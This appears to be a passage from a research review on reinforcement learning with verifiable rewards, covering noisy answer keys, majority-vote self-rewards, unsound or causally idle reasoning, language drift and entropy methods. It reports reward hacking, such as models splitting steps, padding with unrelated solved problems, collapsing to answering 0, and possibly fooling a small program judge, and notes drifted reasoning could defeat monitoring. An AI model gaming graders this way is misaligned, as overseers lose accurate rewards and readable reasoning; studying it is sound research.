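Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another form. They then did a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and other tools and removed 16.4% of the data. Trained on the remaining labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 9 points below the version trained on correct answers, compared with the 5 points that Shao and colleagues had reported. It did no better than a model rewarded for any boxed answer.

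Part of the original finding still holds after this correction, since training on wrong answers raised Qwen's single-attempt accuracy. Zhu and Kang also found that random labels left the model worse than before training, but they didn't assign rewards by coin flip. They gave each problem a fixed random number as its answer, so the same arbitrary answer earned the reward every time, whereas a coin flip gives every solution the same chance of earning it.

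### Errors in the answer key

Most real answer keys are partly right. To imitate one, Rahman and colleagues corrupted a chosen share of the labels in a set of 2,048 problems. For each label they corrupted, they sampled 96 solutions from the model and replaced the correct answer with the most common wrong answer among them, so the reward reinforced a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

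Most models scored about as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as they did with all of them correct. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong. Llama's results on those subjects, and Qwen's on the graph puzzles, got worse once 50% of the labels were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose in almost the same way regardless of the share of wrong labels, so it apparently learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

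The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model ever gives the labelled answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *active* if the model sometimes produces it and *inactive* if it never does. An inactive label gives every solution a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO, while an active label causes solutions with the wrong answer to be rewarded. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8% before training.

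| Share of labels that are wrong | Accuracy with inactive labels | Accuracy with active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, the model in effect trained on the 80 problems with correct answers and still gained 11 points, much as in the scarce-data experiments. With 90% active labels, it performed worse after training than before.

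Training on correctly labelled problems can also improve the model's answers to mislabelled ones, because all problems share the same parameters. Early in training, Yang and colleagues found that the model's most common answer became more accurate on both groups at a similar rate. Later, the mislabelled group fell behind. They derive a threshold for the share of wrong labels below which the correct answers keep gaining on the wrong labels:

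γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled problem helps with a mislabelled one. With γ at 0.5, the threshold is 33% when G_c equals G_n and 67% when G_c is four times G_n. The derivation assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, which won't hold for the hardest problems. Still, it suggests that tolerance might vary between model families because a model that uses general methods should carry more over from one problem to another than a model that memorises answers.

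Rahman and colleagues' 70% figure seems hard to reconcile with Zhu and Kang, who found no safe level of noise. In Zhu and Kang's experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shortfall relative to training on correct labels grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Much of the disagreement is about the baseline, because a Qwen model trained on bad labels can improve a lot over its starting point and still finish well below one trained on good labels. Testing with one attempt per problem may also understate the lasting damage. With several attempts, Zhu and Kang's model trained entirely on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the base model did.

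Zhu and Kang also tested five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, including one designed to correct for noise, and none reliably beat the ordinary version. To study mistakes made by people, they checked a sample of 600 database-query problems from the BIRD dataset and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones. This is some of the best evidence that label errors matter in practice, because the errors are real and the models are much larger than in most of these experiments.

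Errors do less harm when they change from one attempt to the next. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts, choosing at random each time. At 30% noise, Youden's index (J) is 0.4, so the average update still points in the right direction. Models trained without noise passed about 89% of the tests. Those trained with up to 20% noise came within 1 percentage point of that, and those trained with 30% came within about 2 points, though the data at 20% are also compatible with a loss of almost 3 points. At 40% noise, the score fell substantially.

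Plesner and colleagues found that the same amount of noise did more harm when it changed the order of the solutions within a group. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of individual rollouts gave a best score of 86.4%, while reversing the results of whole groups gave 89.1%. They ran most of these comparisons only once or twice.

They also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the predicted reward kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. The policy may have learned to write incorrect programs that this judge kept predicting would pass, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the two judges also had different error rates.

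### When the model grades itself

When there is no answer key, a model's own outputs can supply a proxy reward. Zuo and colleagues proposed majority-vote training in 2025 under the name TTRL. The model answers a problem several times, and each solution that agrees with the most common answer earns a reward of 1. The same year, Zhao and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which rewards confidence instead. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the solution.

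He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what majority voting does to a single problem. If an update went all the way to its optimum, it would change the probability p of the majority answer to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Put more simply, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether it is right or wrong. He and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% as long as it remains the majority answer.

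With majority voting as the reward, a model that is right 40% of the time, with its errors scattered over many answers, would end up always right, but it would end up always wrong if one wrong answer appeared 50% of the time. Majority voting therefore suits models that already know a subject well. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training strengthened the model's first preference in 22 cases and changed whether its answer was right in only 3.

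In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and self-certainty eventually failed for every model. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to everything. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0, so the answer matched the majority.

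The theorem doesn't cover this kind of collapse. It predicts that the model will settle on the initial majority answer to each problem, but here the model found one answer that produced agreement on every problem. Fixed majority labels should prevent this, because the model can't change them by changing its answers. Shao and colleagues used fixed labels from the base model, which may be one reason their majority-vote run went so well.

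Their run was also short, which matters because training on self-generated rewards can collapse late. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, and at first training on majority-vote rewards worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and almost every run eventually got worse. Even with their most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, so an experiment that stopped after 300 steps could have reported a success.

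How a model fails depends on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution favoured short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led the model to repeat itself. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly, once He and colleagues had tuned the settings for each. One reason to combine majority voting with a bonus for unusual answers is to slow this decline.

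He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when training on 128 problems or fewer, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. In one test they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose, so the gain can't have come from learning correct answers to those problems. This was another Qwen model, and the result closely resembles the gains from wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards*.

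Noisy labels can still be useful when combined with majority voting. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting without labels reached 36.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, about the same as training with half the labels wrong. They then combined the two, replacing a label with the majority answer only if that answer had stayed in the lead over time and its share of the votes was growing. With half the labels wrong, the combined method reached 41.9% for active errors and 44.9% for inactive ones. With 90% active errors, it reached only 25.1%, barely above the untrained model.

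### Variety without sound reasoning

A lack of exploration could explain Llama's failures. A model that settles on one approach too early would see its reward saturate quickly and learn little that carries over to new problems. Methods that encourage varied solutions should then help.

Rahman and colleagues found the opposite pattern. During training on eight mathematics problems, Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, yet it did worse on new problems. To measure variety, they sampled 16 solutions to each of eight problems and asked GPT-4o whether pairs of solutions used different strategies. They grouped similar solutions into K clusters and calculated

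diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

where H is the entropy of the cluster sizes. If there is only one cluster, the score is 0.

This score measures how evenly the solutions are spread over the strategies, so Llama's higher score doesn't prove that it used more of them. For example, 16 solutions divided evenly between two strategies get a score of 1, the maximum. If the 16 solutions use six strategies, with six solutions for one and two for each of the others, the score is only 0.86.

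Llama lacked reasoning faithfulness. On mathematics, many of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them. When Rahman and colleagues measured variety among faithful solutions only, Llama's advantage disappeared. On science problems, nearly all the models' solutions were faithful, so faithfulness alone couldn't distinguish good learners from bad ones. On graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen-Math were about equally faithful. But in all three subjects, the model that generalized best had the most varied faithful solutions.

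This is the paper's most important result for structured exploration. A bonus for variety may produce more ways of reaching a memorised answer, which would look like healthy exploration by the ordinary measure. However, the evidence is a correlation across a few models, and the experiments didn't include training that directly rewards variety.

It also depends on a language model's judgement. OpenAI's o3 read each solution and scored it 1 if the reasoning led coherently to the final answer, 0.5 if there were serious gaps, and 0 if the answer didn't follow. Its instructions were to judge whether the reasoning matched the answer, not whether the answer was right, and to overlook minor algebra slips. A coherent derivation of a wrong answer could therefore score 1. It is unclear how o3 would score an invalid method that leads to the stated answer, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing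 out the sixes.

Each measurement used 128 solutions, 16 for each of eight training problems. To check o3's judgments, Rahman and colleagues compared them with those of two other language models, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.75 and 0.65, which indicate substantial agreement. But the comparison covered at most 16 outputs per checkpoint, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The paper's central claim is about Llama, but the judges' agreement on Llama's solutions is unknown. The paper also reports "fair alignment" between the judges and people in a small check.

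### Teaching Llama to reason first

Rahman and colleagues tested whether poor preparation explains Llama's failures by varying two kinds of training that the base version of Llama-3.2-3B received before reinforcement learning. They first trained one copy on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and left another copy unchanged. They then trained versions of each copy to imitate responses to the same 43,500 mathematics prompts, using either long reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer or only the final solutions.

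The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with eight problems, with 70% of the labels wrong, or with rewards from majority voting. The table shows how performance on new problems changed and includes Meta's own instruction-tuned version for comparison.

| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | None or worse | None or worse | None or worse |
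| Final solutions only | None or worse | None or worse | None or worse |
| Reasoning traces only | Modest gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| Extra text and final solutions | No real gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
| Extra text and reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Training on reasoning traces enabled the model to learn from scarce data and majority voting, and extra mathematical text made this effect much larger. The same Llama architecture that had memorised answers could now learn from all three weak rewards. This is good evidence that Qwen and Llama behaved differently because of what they had learned earlier, not because of a fixed property of the Llama design.

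The reasoning traces also raised faithfulness and delayed saturation, as Rahman and colleagues had predicted. That doesn't prove that faithfulness caused the improvement. The traces contained about four times as many tokens as the final solutions and taught the model to write much longer responses, and either could have helped. The paper's example of a "final solution" also includes a short worked derivation, so the experiment compares long reasoning with brief reasoning more than with bare answers. It covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one subject.

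He et al. found a similar benefit from imitation training in Qwen. When a raw 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned rewards by majority vote, they had almost stopped matching the true rewards by step 200. In a version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the match stayed above 80% throughout. For Llama, imitation training only delayed the collapse.

They propose using the collapse to test whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning. A developer trains the model with majority voting and counts the steps until the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training with correct answers. The test needed no answer key and used less than a fifth of the tokens. In its fastest version, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the test clearly separates weak candidates from strong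 ones but may not rank models within either group.

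## Is the reasoning sound when the answer is right?

When Llama failed to learn from weak rewards, many of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them. Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards encourage this, partly because they look for different faults. The steps may be wrong, as in the 16/64 example. They may be valid but have played no part in producing the answer, like a derivation a pupil writes after looking the answer up. Or they may be correct and necessary, but written in a shorthand that nobody else can follow. Each fault can occur without the others, and each needs a different test.

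### What graders find in correct solutions

The most direct way to find wrong steps is to have experts read the solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, asked mathematics graduate students with competition experience to grade solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. On 146 competition problems, 117 answers were right (80.1%), but the graders accepted the reasoning for only 58 of them, about half. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Common faults included guessing from a few examples and assuming the conclusion.

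Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer is a strict standard, since one unjustified step fails the whole solution. It lowers some models' scores much more than others'. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of over 5,000 proofs graded by people, this requirement reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward. Four annotators checked the model's correct answers for unsound reasoning, and the paper sorts the flaws by type.

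| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Skipping a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| A numerical coincidence, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Concluding a general rule from a few cases | 21 |
| A "miracle step", where the right result appears without a derivation | 21 |
| An unproven assumption that happens to be true | 18 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

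Many of these flaws are minor lapses in rigour. Miracle steps are more worrying because the model may be recalling an answer it saw in pre-training. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list contained the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The difference fits the recall explanation but doesn't prove it.

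Leading models of 2025 also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 problems chosen because the small model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered correctly. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Choosing problems this way makes these rates higher than they would be on ordinary problems.

These counts can't establish that outcome rewards caused the flaws, because they don't compare each model with its base.

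### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning even though they never check it. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the steps are correct, and β the chance when they aren't. If a share p of the rollouts has correct steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average GRPO advantage is

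correct steps: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect steps: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, correct steps have a positive average advantage and incorrect steps a negative one, so training makes correct steps more common.

The assumption that α is greater than β is usually reasonable, since valid steps nearly always lead to the right answer and flawed ones often don't. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when a base model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers. It could also weaken when a model has memorised an answer, because the model may give that answer whatever steps it writes. α and β would then be almost equal, and the reward would barely favour correct steps.

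The result is also an average over all incorrect reasoning, so training can still strengthen a common flawed method, like the shortcut in the earlier mathematical example, at first.

To test their claim, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which works like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k after many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models. But the trained model kept its lead in CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts, so some of the base model's apparent successes were right answers with bad reasoning.

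The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The evidence for a lasting advantage therefore comes from two small competitions and one pair of models. It also depends on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the steps. Wen and colleagues ran this model several times on each solution and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. For comparison, the much stronger GPT-5 judged proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* with 90.8% accuracy, about as well as people.

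Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and tracked its progress. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start, and the improvement carried over to AIME problems within 20 training steps. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is right, so flaws that remain when the reward saturates are likely to stay.

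In 1,024 attempts, Mang and colleagues' outcome-trained model found the right answer to 57.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, but a sound solution to only 26.7%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For more than half of the problems it answered correctly, Gemini judged none of its solutions sound.

### Do the steps produce the answer?

Even correct reasoning steps may have no effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the steps affect the answer separately from whether a reader can get the answer from them.

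The first measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), tests how much the answer depends on the written steps. The program cuts the reasoning off after k tokens, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. It then compares p_k with p_T, the probability after all T tokens of reasoning, and averages the difference over every cutting point:

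CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. CIR is close to 0 if the model already assigns its answer a high probability before it writes anything, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

The other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether a reader can work out the answer from the steps alone. The program deletes the stated answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave nearly the same results.

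Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers. Each run used 20,000 examples, eight rollouts per problem and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

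In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. On a logic puzzle, the Llama model eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

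This may be because the model didn't need written reasoning for these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the reasoning models scored about 5 percentage points lower than the direct-answer models on average. Where either measure ended high, the reasoning models scored 18 points higher. Outcome rewards seem to preserve useful reasoning when the model depends on it, but they don't reward informative reasoning otherwise.

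Results on harder tasks support this explanation. CIR and SR rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. SR also generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model. The falls on 17 to 19 tasks therefore don't show that CIR and SR would also fall for large models on difficult mathematics.

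High scores don't mean that the steps are correct. One MATH problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which has the wrong shape and location but the same area. Yu and colleagues print this solution to illustrate the longer, clearer reasoning that training produced. A reader could easily get 4.5 from these steps, and the model may have done so too.

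They tested two remedies. The first was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in a few worked solutions from o3-mini. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero. The table gives approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
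| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without worked solutions to 50–63% with the larger sets. Two to eight examples had a strikingly large effect on SR.

The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model might raise SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues used a version of SR that removes restatements of the question.

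The added rewards don't check whether the steps are true. In one printed example, a model's reasoning was more concrete after training with the SR reward, but it was still wrong. The model had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string alternate between 1s and 0s. It calculated 10 swaps for each of the two possible patterns and then gave −1 as the minimum.

### Reasoning that people can't read

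A model could also reason correctly and rely on every step, but write those steps in language people don't understand. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence between the distribution of human-written reasoning and answers and the model's own distribution.

Outcome rewards provably permit unlimited drift in a model's reasoning. The reward depends only on the answer, so a policy loses no reward by shifting its reasoning towards text that people would almost never write. Imitation training allows only finite drift because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of texts. The theorem shows only that unlimited drift is possible under outcome rewards. Sullivan and Koller point out that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model, which should limit drift in practice.

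Another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems states that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. They conclude that training at the frontier can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance, but I don't think the theorem supports this. People sometimes give wrong answers and the optimal policy never does, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. By this definition, a model that always wrote clear English and never made a mistake would have infinite language drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still counts as drift, because a right answer after wrong steps implies that the steps have changed their meaning. But a model could also replace the wrong steps with correct, readable ones. They didn't test this theorem experimentally.

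Some practical evidence suggests a trade-off between readable reasoning and performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller note that penalizing this made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably lowered performance, so text that looks like nonsense to people can still affect the answer.

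Their own experiments tested when drift appears. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using either DAPO or imitation of worked solutions, with five runs of each. To measure readability, they showed three other small models part of a solution, without the question, and asked them to predict its final answer. In the table's last column, a negative number means solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation training.

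| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The base models often answered the question and then kept inventing new ones, so the first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and they were the only models whose reasoning became harder to follow. The differences were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with about the same accuracy.

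They conclude that drift is a side effect of learning tasks that the base model can't already do. This is plausible, but they tested only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than starting accuracy. Llama and Gemma also solved a few problems before training, so their gains could partly be sharpening. The reader models had at most about a billion parameters, and might have struggled with terse or muddled arithmetic that a person could follow.

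The drift also differed between runs. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning predicted the answers of other runs of the same model less accurately than models trained by imitation did. If this also holds for large models, developers can't assume that one run of a model will be able to monitor the reasoning of another run trained on the same data.

### Rewarding the steps

The main alternative to an outcome reward is to score the reasoning itself. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. 388 solutions had the right answer, but a language model judged that half of these contained a wrong step. An outcome reward would reinforce those wrong steps. It would also penalize the correct steps in failed solutions, where about half the steps were correct.

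The SRaR method uses a checklist (a rubric) for each problem, which GPT-5 writes by comparing correct and flawed solutions. During training, another language model matches each item to a step, adding credit for good reasoning and subtracting it for known mistakes. SRaR compares these scores across rollouts and adds the result to the usual advantage, but only for the tokens in the matching step. A wrong step in a correct solution can therefore have a lower advantage than the steps around it.

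The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. RaR uses a rubric too, but gives one score to the whole solution.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| RaR | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SRaR | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. On the 2025 AIME, 34.5% of RaR's solutions (10 of 29) and 46.7% of SRaR's (14 of 30) had a right answer and no wrong steps, a difference of only four solutions. Part of that difference comes from SRaR's higher accuracy, since only two of RaR's 12 correct answers contained a wrong step. Xie and colleagues present SRaR as the only model whose correct answers contained no wrong steps, but their table shows that this was also true of the untrained model's four correct answers. They didn't run this check on models trained with GRPO or DAPO,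 so it can't show how SRaR compares with an outcome reward.

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a 0-to-10 score from a model trained to apply rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors became more common, apparently because the solutions were more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, which could favour a model trained on its rubrics. However, a comparison with human graders found no such bias.

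Step rewards can also help when every attempt fails. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues give the policy the correct answer, have it write solutions, and keep as a reference the one that makes the answer most probable. If every attempt made without the answer fails, each one is rewarded for how much its steps raise the probability of the rest of the reference. This needs no separate grader. But a solution written to reach a known answer may be a rationalization, and the method doesn't check that the reference's steps are valid.

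The main objection to step rewards is that models learn to exploit the grader, which is why DeepSeek-AI avoided learned graders for R1-Zero. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways this happened in training. When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many trivial steps. Under a different formula, they put the whole solution into one step, so one approval earned full marks. Others added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the grader scored that instead. These models received perfect rewards while their test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

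Xie and colleagues saw similar behaviour. RaR's rubric rewarded visible checking, and training with it raised the average number of self-correction phrases per solution from about one to 25. In RaR, 48.1% of solutions went round in loops, and these were correct much less often than the others. SRaR reduced the share to 26.5%. However, SRaR's training collapsed when the comparison of step scores across rollouts was removed, and the model wrote everything as a single step.

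A grader can also mistakenly give good reasoning a low score. Mang and colleagues kept their scoring model fixed during training, and they warn that it may undervalue new but valid methods as the policy improves. This matters for structured exploration, which is meant to find such methods.

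## Training trials that reward varied answers

The Countdown experiments showed that reinforcement learning can leave a model almost never starting a solution that it is able to finish. One way to prevent this is to change the training objective to reward variety. Some methods favour tokens the model is unsure about, some favour answers it has rarely given, and others remove the part of the usual objective that favours agreement between attempts.

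### Why entropy falls during training

Entropy usually falls because the model already favoured most of the tokens that earn reward. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If training raises the right token to 95%, entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the right token had instead started at 10%, raising it to 20% would have increased entropy to 0.72 bits.

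Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general version of this. Under a simplifying assumption, the change in entropy at one point in a solution is proportional to

−(average of A × L × π)

where A is a token's advantage, π is its probability, and L is how far its log-probability lies above the average. Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are also the likely ones. A base model that is already good at a task will therefore tend to lose entropy when it trains on that task.

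Some of this loss is harmless, since a model that is always right on its first attempt doesn't need alternatives. It becomes a problem when the model settles too early. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) points out that GRPO learns by comparing rollouts, so training stalls as the rollouts become alike. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a × exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. If the formula holds down to zero entropy, performance can't rise above b − a. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which the policy's entropy grows so high that noise overwhelms the learning signal.

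### Looser clipping and entropy bonuses

The most widely used remedy is a small change to clipping. The usual limit of 20% on how much a token's probability can change per update holds back the growth of rare tokens but not of common ones, as the experiments with random rewards illustrated. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. If every update went exactly to the limit, a token's probability would take 22 updates to grow from 1% to 50% with the 20% limit and 16 with the 28% limit.

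Rounding errors can undo this. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes the measured change in a token's probability too large on average. Rare tokens then reach the upper limit too soon. After they fixed the numerical errors, their model reached 79% on the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and 71% on the harder one, without a new exploration method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, besides clipping, entropy depends on how varied the training data is and whether the program makes several updates from the same rollouts.

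Petrenko and colleagues also report that test accuracy rises with the total entropy a model has accumulated during training. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the total can only grow during a run and accuracy usually grows too. Their comparison between algorithms is more informative. Algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse than those that kept it steady.

An entropy bonus is an older and more direct method. It adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small constant, to the quantity that training maximises. But it rewards uncertainty everywhere, even in routine arithmetic.

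Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, tried to be more selective. They observed that entropy was higher at connecting words such as "because" and "however", in sentences where the model checks its work, and in steps that the base model rarely wrote. Their method gives tokens at uncertain points a larger advantage:

new advantage = A + min(0.4 × H, |A| / 2)

H is the entropy at that token. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with one success, the correct rollout had an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. At a token where H is 1 (in natural-logarithm units), these become +3.05 and −0.19. The method therefore reinforces uncertain choices more when the answer is right and penalizes them less when it is wrong.

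The program treats H as a constant, so the policy isn't rewarded for becoming less certain. A stronger push towards a token makes the model more certain at that point, and overall entropy ended slightly lower than with GRPO alone. The looser clipping limit did more than the new term to prevent entropy from collapsing. Without the looser limit, GRPO's entropy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the version with both the looser limit and the new term.

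The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@k, in percent.

| Test | k | Base model | GRPO | GRPO + entropy bonus | GRPO + entropy-based advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 2.2 / 50.0 | 10.7 / 50.0 | 9.3 / 50.0 | 11.8 / 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 5.2 / 66.7 | 11.9 / 46.7 | 16.0 / 50.0 | 12.6 / 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 128 | 28.3 / 90.4 | 55.6 / 91.6 | 54.3 / 90.4 | 57.8 / 91.6 |
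| MATH-500 | 16 | 54.4 / 88.8 | 55.3 / 65.4 | 57.4 / 70.4 | 58.5 / 74.0 |

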